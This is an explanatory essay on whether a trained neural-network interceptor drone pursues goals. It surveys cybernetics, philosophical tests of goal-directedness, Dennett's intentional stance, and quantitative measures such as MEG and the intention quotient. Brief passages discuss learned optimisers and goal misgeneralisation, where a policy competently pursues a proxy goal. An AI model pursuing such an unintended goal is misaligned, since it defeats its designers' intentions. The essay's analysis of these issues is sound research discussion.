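# Can a learned controller pursue a goal if it has no concept of trying?

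## What is being asked about a learned controller

A controller continually turns what it senses into actions, which affect what it senses next. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are controllers. In a learned controller, the rule linking input to action comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than being written by an engineer. Many learned controllers home in on something, such as a gate on a racecourse, a landing pad or another vehicle. People say that a drone doing this is going after its target or trying to catch it. Whether that is literally true of a system with no concept of trying is a question in the philosophy of action. It also matters in practice, because someone who takes the description literally will expect the system to keep going after the target when circumstances change.

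### The interceptor and its training

The interceptor in this example is a small flying vehicle whose job is to hit a second, moving vehicle. Its sensors measure its own velocity and orientation, and the target's position and velocity relative to it, a hundred times a second. A small neural network turns these measurements into a thrust and a rate of turn. The network keeps no memory from one moment to the next, and the same measurements always produce the same command. It never generates several candidate actions and compares them. Engineers call the vehicle in this role "the pursuer" for convenience, but the name is not evidence that it pursues a goal.

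The interceptor is imaginary, but it closely resembles a real one. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with two layers of 256 units each to fly a drone and catch another drone in a net. The training program gave the network 10 points for a catch and deducted 30 for crashing or leaving the arena. At every time step it also deducted a thousandth of a point for each metre between net and target, with further small deductions for bumping the other drone and for violent rotation. A second network learned to evade at the same time, with the catch and distance terms reversed. Training took about an hour and a half on one machine. The first network then flew a real drone against a simulated evader and made seven catches in 28 seconds.

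Training produces a policy, the fixed rule that gives the controller's action for each input. At the start, the network's weights are arbitrary and its commands are useless. The training program adds some randomness to the commands, runs an episode, and totals the reward. It then adjusts the weights so that commands from episodes with better-than-usual totals become more likely in similar circumstances, and commands from worse episodes become less likely. After enough repetitions, the vehicle flies at the target, though nobody has given the network a definition of a target. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The interceptor receives no reward in flight, and its policy has no input through which reward could affect its commands.

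One natural way to describe such a policy is as a bundle of heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that links a cue to an action without working out the consequences, such as "target off to the left, bank left". Here the word refers to a regularity in how the policy's outputs depend on its inputs, not to a sentence stored in the weights. A policy can contain many such regularities, including some that nobody has named.

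Reward training also tends to teach some features of a policy before others. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) derives this exactly for a simplified agent. The agent is penalized for effort (weighted by α), for distance from the target during an episode of length T, and for distance from the target when the episode ends (weighted by g). Without the penalty for distance during the episode, the error in where the agent ends up shrinks at a rate proportional to α/T + g, while the error in every other feature of its path shrinks at a rate proportional to α/T. If g is nine times α/T, the agent learns where to finish ten times as fast as it learns the rest of its path.

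This result may not carry over to the interceptor, for two reasons. The simplified agent commits to its whole sequence of moves at the start of an episode, without feedback, whereas the interceptor corrects its course throughout. Also, a penalty that grows with distance is informative even after a wide miss, which a reward for contact alone would not be. Still, the model shows that a trainer who wants contact can reward something slightly different and get a policy that stops short of the target. With the same numbers, the best possible policy covers only nine-tenths of the distance to the target's final position, because the penalty for the extra effort would outweigh the benefit of getting closer.

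Whether a controller chooses its actions by foresight matters for what follows. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) defines a model as a theory of the environment's state and of how an agent's decisions affect it. A model-based controller uses such a model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses among them based on those predictions. A model-free controller, such as the interceptor, chooses by stored values or habits shaped by past reward and makes no predictions when it acts.

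Neither success on a task nor the label "model-free" shows whether a controller plans. Patsantzis used a model-based solver to train a model-free controller on grid navigation, in random mazes and on open lake maps, and found that the controller solved every problem that the solver had solved. "Model-free" usually describes how engineers built and trained a network, and such a network may still learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They studied an agent with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. From the agent's internal activations, they could read the routes it was going to take and see it revise them, and they could change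 its behavior by altering those activations.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if a policy can reach long-horizon goals within a bounded failure rate, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy alone. The proof covers agents that take a goal as an input, so it does not apply to the interceptor, which takes none and has a single task that lasts a few seconds. But the Sokoban result does mean that "it does not plan" is a claim about the inside of a network that somebody would have to check, whereas this report stipulates it for the interceptor.

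### Three things that "not really trying" can mean

Someone who learns how the interceptor works may well say that it is not really trying to hit anything. They could mean one of three things, and different evidence would bear on each.

They may mean that it does not reliably steer to the target. The drone of Gavin and colleagues gives this complaint some substance. In an arena 40 metres square, the network caught a target flown by the learned evader in 66.5% of episodes. Pure pursuit, a hand-written rule that flies straight at the target's current position, managed 24.6%. Against a target that simply hovered, pure pursuit never failed, and the trained network succeeded in 20.7% of episodes. It rarely crashed in the others; mostly the ten-second clock ran out. Gavin and colleagues suspect that it seldom met a stationary target in training, since the evader was always fleeing, and a network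 without memory cannot register that a target has been still for some time. Anyone who watched only the hovering trials could be forgiven for saying that the drone was not trying. But this is a complaint about performance, relative to a set of conditions, and flight tests can answer it. (In a small arena, a network trained there caught 90.7% of hovering targets.)

Suppose better training removes the fault and the interceptor reaches its target in every condition tested. The complaint may survive, because the speaker may have meant that no state inside the vehicle, between the numbers coming in and the commands going out, amounts to trying. More flight tests would not settle this. One would need to examine the network and know what to look for, which depends on whether trying consists in an intention, a bodily effort, a process of guidance or something else.

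Or they may grant that the vehicle makes attempts and deny only that it can represent them as attempts. On the ordinary view, a dog that scratches at a closed door is trying to get out, even if it can't think that it is making an attempt that might fail. A concept of trying is roughly the capacity for such thoughts, about oneself or others.

These three can occur separately in practice as well as in theory. A beginner at archery may miss all afternoon while trying hard and knowing that she is trying, so an attempt does not require reliable steering. A marble in a funnel reaches the hole every time without trying. The dog makes attempts but lacks the concept. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues is an intermediate case. It has internal states that represent its own future moves and help to bring them about, and someone might count carrying out such a plan as an attempt. The researchers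 found that it represented which squares it would step onto and which way it would push each box, but they did not test whether it represented itself as attempting something.

An answer to one reading of the question doesn't settle the others. The interceptor very probably has no concept of trying. To conclude that it isn't trying, we would need an argument that trying requires the concept, and to conclude that it isn't pursuing anything, we would need another argument. Neither conclusion implies that the interceptor will give up if the target does something odd, because that claim needs evidence about how the vehicle behaves.

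### Selection and control

Much of the disagreement about such systems is over whether a system must search in order to have a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the related concept of an optimiser strictly. A system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; its human designer did the optimising. In machine learning, the training algorithm takes the designer's place and searches through possible weights. Whether the resulting network is also an optimiser is an open question.

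Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimisation. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. It can return to any option, looking at one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A control process takes exactly one path. His central example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets partial feedback from its sensors on the way and must act on it immediately. Each action affects which outcomes the missile can still reach.

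The difference affects what an observer can measure. A selection process has an explicit set of options and an explicit standard, so an observer can compare its output with a random pick. The alternatives a controller avoided never happened, so the observer has to decide what they were and, if the controller does not represent an objective, infer the objective too. Demski concludes that in that case there is no single correct objective to measure the controller against. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the interceptor's goal from its flight path.

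Training the interceptor is more or less selection, and the interceptor in flight is a controller. Control can be the right method even for a system that has the resources to search. If the water in a tub is too cold, the right action is to switch the heater on, and simulating other on-off sequences would not find a better one.

To ask when a controller becomes something like an agent, Demski lines up five cases.

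- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. It does one job, perhaps very well, and always in the same way.
- A thermostat adds feedback. It has a sensor, an actuator and a policy of correcting the temperature when the reading is off. Actual thermostats store the target temperature, but Demski points out that one could spread the link between sensing and correcting over so many parts that no single place in the device represented the target.
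- A plant adds complexity. It has no apparent target represented anywhere, and it nevertheless achieves complicated things in a complicated environment.
- A guided missile adds a simple model of the world, with which it tracks the target's location. Any planning it does probably runs on formulae and not on search, though Demski says that he is unsure about real missiles.
- A chess program adds search. It still has to play each game once, with every move counting, so it is a controller. But it picks each move by considering and evaluating a great many, so it has a selection process inside it.

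Only the chess program clearly meets the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before that point, but he does not say where. The ordinary thermostat and the missile have explicit targets, but the plant, which comes between them in the series, does not. A theory based on represented goals will therefore rank the cases differently from one based on the range of disturbances a system can overcome.

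The interceptor resembles the missile in that it receives the target's location, and the plant in that it has no component that anyone designed to hold a goal. Its inputs include its own velocity as well as the target's position, and it remains unclear whether anything in the network marks the target's position as the thing to be reached. In Demski's distinction, whether a system is a selection process depends on what goes on inside it, while whether it is a control process depends on what it brings about, whatever the mechanism. He ends the essay still "somewhat confused", and allows that the distinction may work better for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying systems.

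### Two questions and three views

The first question is whether the interceptor pursues its target, meaning that it acts for a goal rather than merely ending up at the target. The second is what the answer would let someone predict about the vehicle in conditions that its training left out. Answering one question need not answer the other. Two people might agree about every flight path the interceptor would take in every possible circumstance and still disagree over the word "pursue", and then settling their disagreement would not help anyone predict anything. But if the answer depends on something in the vehicle that also governs how it behaves when a familiar cue no longer leads to the target, knowing the answer could help predict a great deal.

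There are three competing views of what pursuing a goal requires. The first is that robust steering towards a target is enough. *The Road to Wanting*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, comes close to this view when it describes an object that keeps changing course around ravines to reach the bottom of a mountain as "wantlike", but not a rock that just rolls. The second is that the system must represent the goal internally and that this representation must help to produce the action, so two vehicles could fly identical paths while only one pursues a goal. The third is that a habitual or trained action can be for something because of what past learning rewarded, even if the agent does no search and doesn't represent the goal when it acts.

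## The view that steering towards a target is enough

On the first view, the interceptor pursues its target if it reaches the target from many starting points and by many routes, correcting for gusts and evasive turns, whatever is going on inside it. Watching it fly is therefore enough to find out. People already seem to attribute goals in this way. They say that a falcon is after a pigeon because they see it turn when the pigeon turns, without examining its brain. The view also allows one standard to apply to falcons, missiles and people without first settling which of them have minds.

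### Purpose as negative feedback

The modern version of the view came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for anti-aircraft guns that was meant to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as narrowing the gap between the current state and a goal.

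Wiener and Bigelow made this into a general theory with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes any object purely by its inputs, the outside events that modify it, and its outputs, the changes it produces in its surroundings. They call behavior active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behavior is purposeful, in their sense, if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event.

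They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they base the idea on human action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. They also deny that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but it works the same way whether or not it hits anything. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it has negative feedback. The remaining error between torpedo and target controls what the torpedo does next, and signals from the target restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. The interceptor has negative feedback too, since each command depends on the target's current position relative to it.

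The most interesting evidence in the essay concerns feedback that goes wrong. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot badly. The light is then on its other side, the stronger signal swings the machine back too far, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that purposeful movement in people depends on the same kind of control as in the machine. This is only an analogy, but it describes a failure of purposeful movement in people entirely in engineering terms.

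On their account, purposeful behavior need not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and both behave purposefully. Since they classify by behavior alone, an interceptor that flew ahead of its target would show predictive behavior even if nothing inside it predicted anything. Rosenblueth and Wiener made the general point more bluntly in 1950, with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls drove it.

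Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions may be too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that they never define "correlation", and that in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. A wind-up car that runs until it hits a wall would then qualify as purposeful, since it supplies its own energy and ends in a definite relationship with the wall. To exclude the car, the definition has to require feedback, because no signal from the wall guided it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent about this requirement. They write that all purposeful behavior may require feedback, yet their examples of purposeful behavior include some without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which ends before any signal from the frog could correct it.

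### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers, chiefly Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961), moved the emphasis from the feedback mechanism to the pattern of behavior it produces. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives short versions of their two tests.

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
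- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, for disturbances within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

Neither definition mentions wanting, aiming or purpose, so the account does not explain goals in terms of goals. Both are also easy to turn into experiments. An engineer can release the interceptor from fifty different positions, and can then push it off course or make the target swerve. (Psychologists have a stricter procedure of this sort, the test for a controlled variable, which looks for the quantity that a system protects against disturbance.)

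The phrase "within a certain range" means that the tests never give a plain yes or no. The drone that Gavin and colleagues trained in the large arena is persistent in catching a fleeing target, but much less so in catching a hovering one. A supporter of the behavioral view can accept this and use the flight records to determine how far, and under which conditions, the drone pursues the target.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) sets out Nagel's reasons for looking at behavior. One rival account ties goals to an agent's intentions. Nagel objected that a tadpole develops into a frog, and the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%, without anything like a belief or a desire. A second rival, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, ties goals to an evolved program that encodes the endpoint of a process. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed in this sense but has no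 goal. He added that people judge goals reliably even though nobody can observe the program, so their judgments must rest on something else.

Okasha rejects this last argument because how people recognize that something is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. A doctor may recognize measles by the rash, but measles is an infection. The same reply weakens the argument from the falcon, which shows only that people learn about goals from behavior. The goal could still be something inside the bird.

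The behavioral view also makes a system's history irrelevant. On Nagel's account, goal-directedness depends on how a system's parts work together now, so a system that formed by accident could be goal-directed. A designer's intentions do not give a system this property either. As Tugby notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a designer could unintentionally build a weapon organized to kill innocent people. By the same reasoning, the reward that the trainers chose for the interceptor does not determine what it pursues.

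A marble in a bowl seems to pass both tests. Released from any point on the rim, it ends at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way down. Nagel therefore added a third condition, orthogonality, to exclude processes that simply result from physical law. Okasha calls the condition "somewhat obscure", but it requires, roughly, that the quantities the system coordinates could vary independently if the system's own organization didn't link them. The marble fails this condition because its position fixes the force that pulls it back. In a heated room, by contrast, any temperature can occur with the heater on or off, and only the thermostat's wiring links the two. Likewise, physics allows the interceptor to bank left or right whatever the direction of the target, and the trained weights pair a target on the left with a bank to the left.

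The condition works, but the resulting view does not rest on outward behavior alone. Whether two quantities are independent in this sense depends on how the system works, which an engineer would check by cutting a wire or replacing the network. The view still does not require the system to represent a goal.

### Seeking what is not there

Suppose a false echo makes the interceptor's sensors register a target in an empty patch of sky. The vehicle turns towards the patch, corrects for wind and arrives. We would naturally say that it was pursuing a target that did not exist. Yet on the 1943 account, a purpose involves a relation to another object whose signals guide the behavior, and here there is no such object.

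The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this difficulty in 1963 with the example of a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Tugby explains that the difficulty belongs to a wider problem about failure. Theories like Braithwaite's identify a goal from trials in which similar systems reached it, but much behavior is directed to goals that nothing ever reaches. The machine that overshoots the moving light, for example, may miss every time. Scheffler saw that dropping the requirement of success creates a new problem, because without successes to look at, the cat's crouching fits the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird just as well as the hypothesis that it is waiting for a mouse.

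The obvious reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, which can be true even when there is no mouse. With a learned controller, an engineer can test this kind of claim by copying the policy into a simulator and rerunning the situation with a vehicle where the echo was, which can't be done with a cat.

Two difficulties remain. The first is that the cat might also have chased a bird, had one come out. If so, perhaps its goal was never more specific than small prey. The second is that a statement about what would happen can be false for irrelevant reasons. If any real target carried a jammer that blinded the interceptor, the interceptor would not have hit a real vehicle, but it seems wrong to conclude that it wasn't after one. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" helps only if one can say what counts as interference without defining it as "whatever stops it from reaching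 its goal", because that definition already uses the notion of a goal.

Tugby observes that philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define "fragile" as "would break if struck". He considers whether goal-directedness, like fragility on some accounts, is a real disposition that no list of conditional statements fully captures. If so, the attempt to define goals away has failed, but people can still judge goals by behavior, just as they rightly call wine glasses fragile because of what happens to them.

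Scheffler's objection is stronger when applied to some human pursuits. A person can spend years trying to square the circle, which is impossible, and it is hard to say what they would do if they found the construction. No such case arises for the interceptor.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett based goals on behavior in a different way. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that its parts do what they are for, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what is sensible given them.

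To predict the interceptor's flight, a physicist would have to simulate currents and airflow, while an engineer could work through the network's many thousands of weights. Someone who knows neither the physics nor the weights can assume that the vehicle wants to hit the target and knows where it is, and will correctly predict that the vehicle will swing left when the target breaks left. For Dennett, to have a goal is just to be a system whose behavior this strategy predicts well, so successful prediction is not merely a symptom of some further fact.

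The false echo is less of a problem here. An observer using this strategy attributes beliefs as well as desires, and so can say that the interceptor wants to hit a target and believes one is in the empty patch. That description predicts exactly where the interceptor flies.

The strategy of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires seems too easy to apply, since even a stone could be said to want to stay where it is. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which someone could describe as believing that it is at the center of the civilized world and wanting to remain there. He answers that this description adds no predictive power, because anyone who adopts it already knows that the lectern will stay put and has to read that fact into its "desires". For a falling stone, the strategy leads to a false prediction. If the stone wanted to reach the ground, we should expect it to roll off a table that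 got in the way, but it stays on the table.

A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because the strategy works on it. An observer who assumes that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees will correctly predict that it runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window. However, "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is just as short and accurate. The intentional description therefore adds little, and Dennett was content to apply it to thermostats in that modest sense. This is a smaller problem for the view than it sounds, because the description attributes no feelings or responsibility to the thermostat. *Selection vs Control* also gives a series of cases, from a bottle cap to a chess program, which suggests that any boundary will look arbitrary to someone.

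A subtler objection is that how much the intentional stance improves prediction depends on who is predicting. A being that could compute the physics of everything would never need the stance, so it might seem that nothing has goals for such a being. Dennett replied that it would be missing a real pattern. Many different sequences of gusts and turns end in the same collision, and a list of the particles' motions does not show this.

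### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett left "predicts well" informal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing it is optimising some objective than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or the right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves one way or the other.

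An analyst begins with a causal model, a record of which things affect which. In a model of a mouse looking for cheese, the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The analyst then proposes that the move is a decision and that it serves a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

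A utility function alone does not predict behavior, because a system can have an objective and still make mistakes. So for each average utility that some policy could achieve, the analyst finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. In a problem with a single move, all these policies have the same form: the probability of a move is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the move's expected utility and β measures how reliably the system picks the better move. The choice is random when β is 0, and the better move becomes almost certain as β grows.

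From this family the analyst selects the policy that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and subtracts the score that random guessing would earn. Let π be the mouse's actual policy, q any policy in the family, D a decision, O what the mouse observes before it, and n the number of options. Then

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions in an episode and E is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

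Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and the score is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. The best predictor in the family gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, so its average log score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing between two options always scores log₂ 0.5, which is −1. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A more confident predictor that gave the cheese side a probability of 0.99 would improve on guessing by only 0.32 bits, because it gives a probability of just 0.01 to what happens in a tenth of trials. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1.

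MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has several desirable properties. Doubling every utility, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the score. Random behavior gets the minimum, 0, and a policy that always takes the uniquely best option gets the maximum. The score is also 0 if a system's decisions cannot affect the utility.

The formula also gives a stone a score of 0, because a stone has only one option, so n is 1 and both logarithms are 0. This result depends on listing only the options the stone actually has. If an analyst credited it with "left", "right" and "stay", it would always "stay", and would score log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, for a supposed desire to stay. But computing MEG requires running alternative policies in the environment, and a stone can't carry out "left".

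A thermostat has two real options at each check, so each check can add up to one bit of evidence. Over a winter these bits add up to an enormous total, which makes sense only as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A winter of readings leaves no doubt that the thermostat's switching is related to the temperature, but the total doesn't measure how sophisticated the thermostat is. Comparing its total with the interceptor's would be pointless unless the two had made similar numbers of decisions among similar numbers of options.

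Dennett's test compares the intentional description with simpler descriptions of the mechanism, whereas MEG compares it only with chance. A thermostat therefore gets the maximum MEG score even though "the switch closes below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour perfectly. A method that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 is closer to Dennett's in this respect, because it estimates the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

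Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance on an objective is accidental, and consistent avoidance is not accidental. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, a change that would be worth making to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

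The formula does not depend on how a system arrives at its choices. One interceptor might find each command in an enormous lookup table, while another generates candidate courses, predicts where each would lead, and takes the best. If they issue the same commands in the same circumstances, they have the same score for every utility function. On the behavioral view this is the right result, since both will chase the target equally persistently in those circumstances. Someone who thinks that pursuit requires planning will regard it as a fatal defect.

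The measure can also be used when nobody knows the objective. The analyst chooses some variables that the system might be optimising, then searches for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, both scores fell. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could succeed by luck, but its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares described its behaviour better than the true reward did.

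They also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the interceptor's commands affect contact only through the relative position of the two vehicles, for example, its score for relative position is at least as high as its score for contact. A high score for contact therefore can't show that the vehicle gets close merely as a means of hitting the target.

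### The intention quotient

A second measure comes from work on accountability, and the leading example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, ask whether the car behaved as it would have if it had been meant to cause the collision. They calculate three probabilities of the event from a given situation: P under the car's actual policy, P(max) under the policy most likely to bring it about, and P(min) under the policy least likely to. The intention quotient is

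(P − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

They call the denominator the scope of agency. If it is close to zero, the car had almost no effect on whether the collision happened, and they draw no conclusion. Otherwise, they treat a quotient above an upper threshold as evidence of intentional behavior and one below a lower threshold as evidence against it. For a sequence of situations, they average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

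The comparison policies exclude cars that crawl along or stop for no reason. Such a car would almost never hit anyone, so including it would lower P(min) and make ordinary driving look more like an attempt to cause a collision. When a case remains undecided, the method generates nearby scenarios in which, say, the car was slower or the pedestrian came into view earlier, and recalculates the result for each. This uses the same reasoning as asking what Scheffler's cat would have done in different circumstances.

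Their definition covers policies without randomness, but they discuss extending it. Extended in the natural way to the mouse, it gives results that differ from MEG:

| Policy | MEG (bits) | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 |

MEG rises as a system moves further from chance in either direction, whereas the quotient rises as the system gets closer to the best available policy. The quotient looks more useful for assigning blame, since it distinguishes a car that seeks collisions from one that avoids them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes it as a tool for determining responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

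However, the formula doesn't test for everything its name implies. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" for the state of the world that an agent plans towards, and they assume that agents trained by reward plan implicitly. By stipulation, the interceptor does no planning when it acts, but it would have the same quotient as a planner with the same flight record.

### Whether any such measure is objective

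Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. Much of their case consists of variations on the mouse example, several of them aimed directly at MEG.

In a grid with no cheese, the mouse scores 0 for goal-directedness towards cheese, because no move affects the outcome and the only policy in the predicting family is the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, since every policy does equally well in such a grid and random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. They are aware of the proof that the score is 0, but answer that 0 is also the highest score possible there, so all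 behavior in the grid is equally goal-directed. This is true, but only in the sense that none of the behavior is goal-directed towards cheese.

The example does expose a different problem, because a starving mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores 0. This is Scheffler's difficulty again, and the remedy is also the same, which is to widen the set of trials. If half the trials contain cheese and the mouse always goes to it, the score is half a bit per move.

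Next they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, because if every policy achieves the same average utility, the most random policy with that average is the uniformly random one. This follows directly from the definition, so it doesn't depend on the proof about causal influence. They suggest that the proof may not cover this case, because an analyst could still model the mouse as making choices that lead to different states with the same utility. The result would change only if the analyst also gave weight to something the mouse can affect, such as how soon it falls in, and a positive score would then be appropriate.

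Their objection about granularity is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. As long as all of these are in the same place, its movements do not show which one it wants. The definition does not resolve this, because someone has to choose the variables before anything can be computed. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the choice matters a great deal. With a rich enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "optimising" its own actions, so they recommend leaving a system's actions out of the variables.

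Experiments can still often distinguish between candidate goals. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, about plankton that change their depth during the day. Tests with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. The habit probably evolved because of a benefit that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. A behavioral test identifies light as the goal, since the plankton follow the light when an experimenter separates it from that benefit. Such tests can't describe a goal so exactly that no further question of the same kind arises, but it's doubtful that people's goals can be described that exactly either, since someone who wants a coffee may have no preference about the cup.

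Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects the first to do. The usual methods for such problems become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This would be a serious obstacle to measuring two drones that were still learning from each other. After training, however, an evader with fixed weights is part of the interceptor's environment. Difficulty of computation also doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves remark that absence of measurement is no evidence of absence.

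Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score is always relative to a choice of variables, options, utility function and conditions, but they go too far in inferring that it isn't objective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two analysts who make the same choices will compute the same MEG for the interceptor, whatever result they want. Their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that behavior alone does not single out one description as *the* goal. In practice the disagreement is small. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures in suitable settings, and they propose studying agents in simulations and looking for features such as persistence, which Braithwaite and Nagel would have recognized.

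The most serious limitation of these tests, for anyone who wants to forecast what a controller will do, is that their results depend on the conditions. Suppose that a mouse has only ever met cheese in yellow wrappers. "Get cheese" and "get to something yellow" predict its moves equally well and earn the same score. Their predictions differ only in trials with white cheese or an empty wrapper. If the mouse then runs expertly to the wrapper, it shows goal misgeneralisation, which is competent behavior directed at something other than the intended goal. Behavioral tests would reveal this only if somebody thought to run such a trial. MacDermott and colleagues grant that reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned might work better, because it might show which variables the network is directed at in a way that holds up when the conditions change. But in 2024 they judged behavioral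 measures to be more practical.

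## The view that a goal must be represented inside the system

On the second view, a system pursues a goal only if some state inside it represents the goal and helps to produce its actions. The mouse that has only ever encountered cheese in yellow wrappers is pursuing cheese if its movements depend on a representation of cheese, and yellow things if they depend on a representation of yellow things. The view also distinguishes the lookup-table interceptor from the one that plans, although both issue the same commands.

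Behavior still counts as evidence of an internal goal, as a rash does of measles. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adapts Dennett's intentional stance by taking the success of explanations by belief and desire as a sign that a system really has beliefs and desires.

### Reasons as causes

Philosophers usually trace the causal part of this view to Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On his account, a person acts for a reason when she favors actions of a certain kind, believes that what she is doing is of that kind, and does it because of that attitude and belief. Davidson took this "because" to be causal. When a woman flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it, her desire and belief cause her action.

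Davidson argued that people can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Suppose the woman also knows that the light would scare off a burglar, and would be glad of that, but she flips the switch only to find her book. Either reason would justify flipping the switch, but only wanting to find her book explains why she did it. Davidson challenged anyone who denied that reasons are causes to explain this difference another way.

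A movement can be caused by a desire and a belief without being intentional, as Davidson himself pointed out in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, a circuit in a machine that stores the target's coordinates might overheat and jam the rudder to the left, where the target happens to be.

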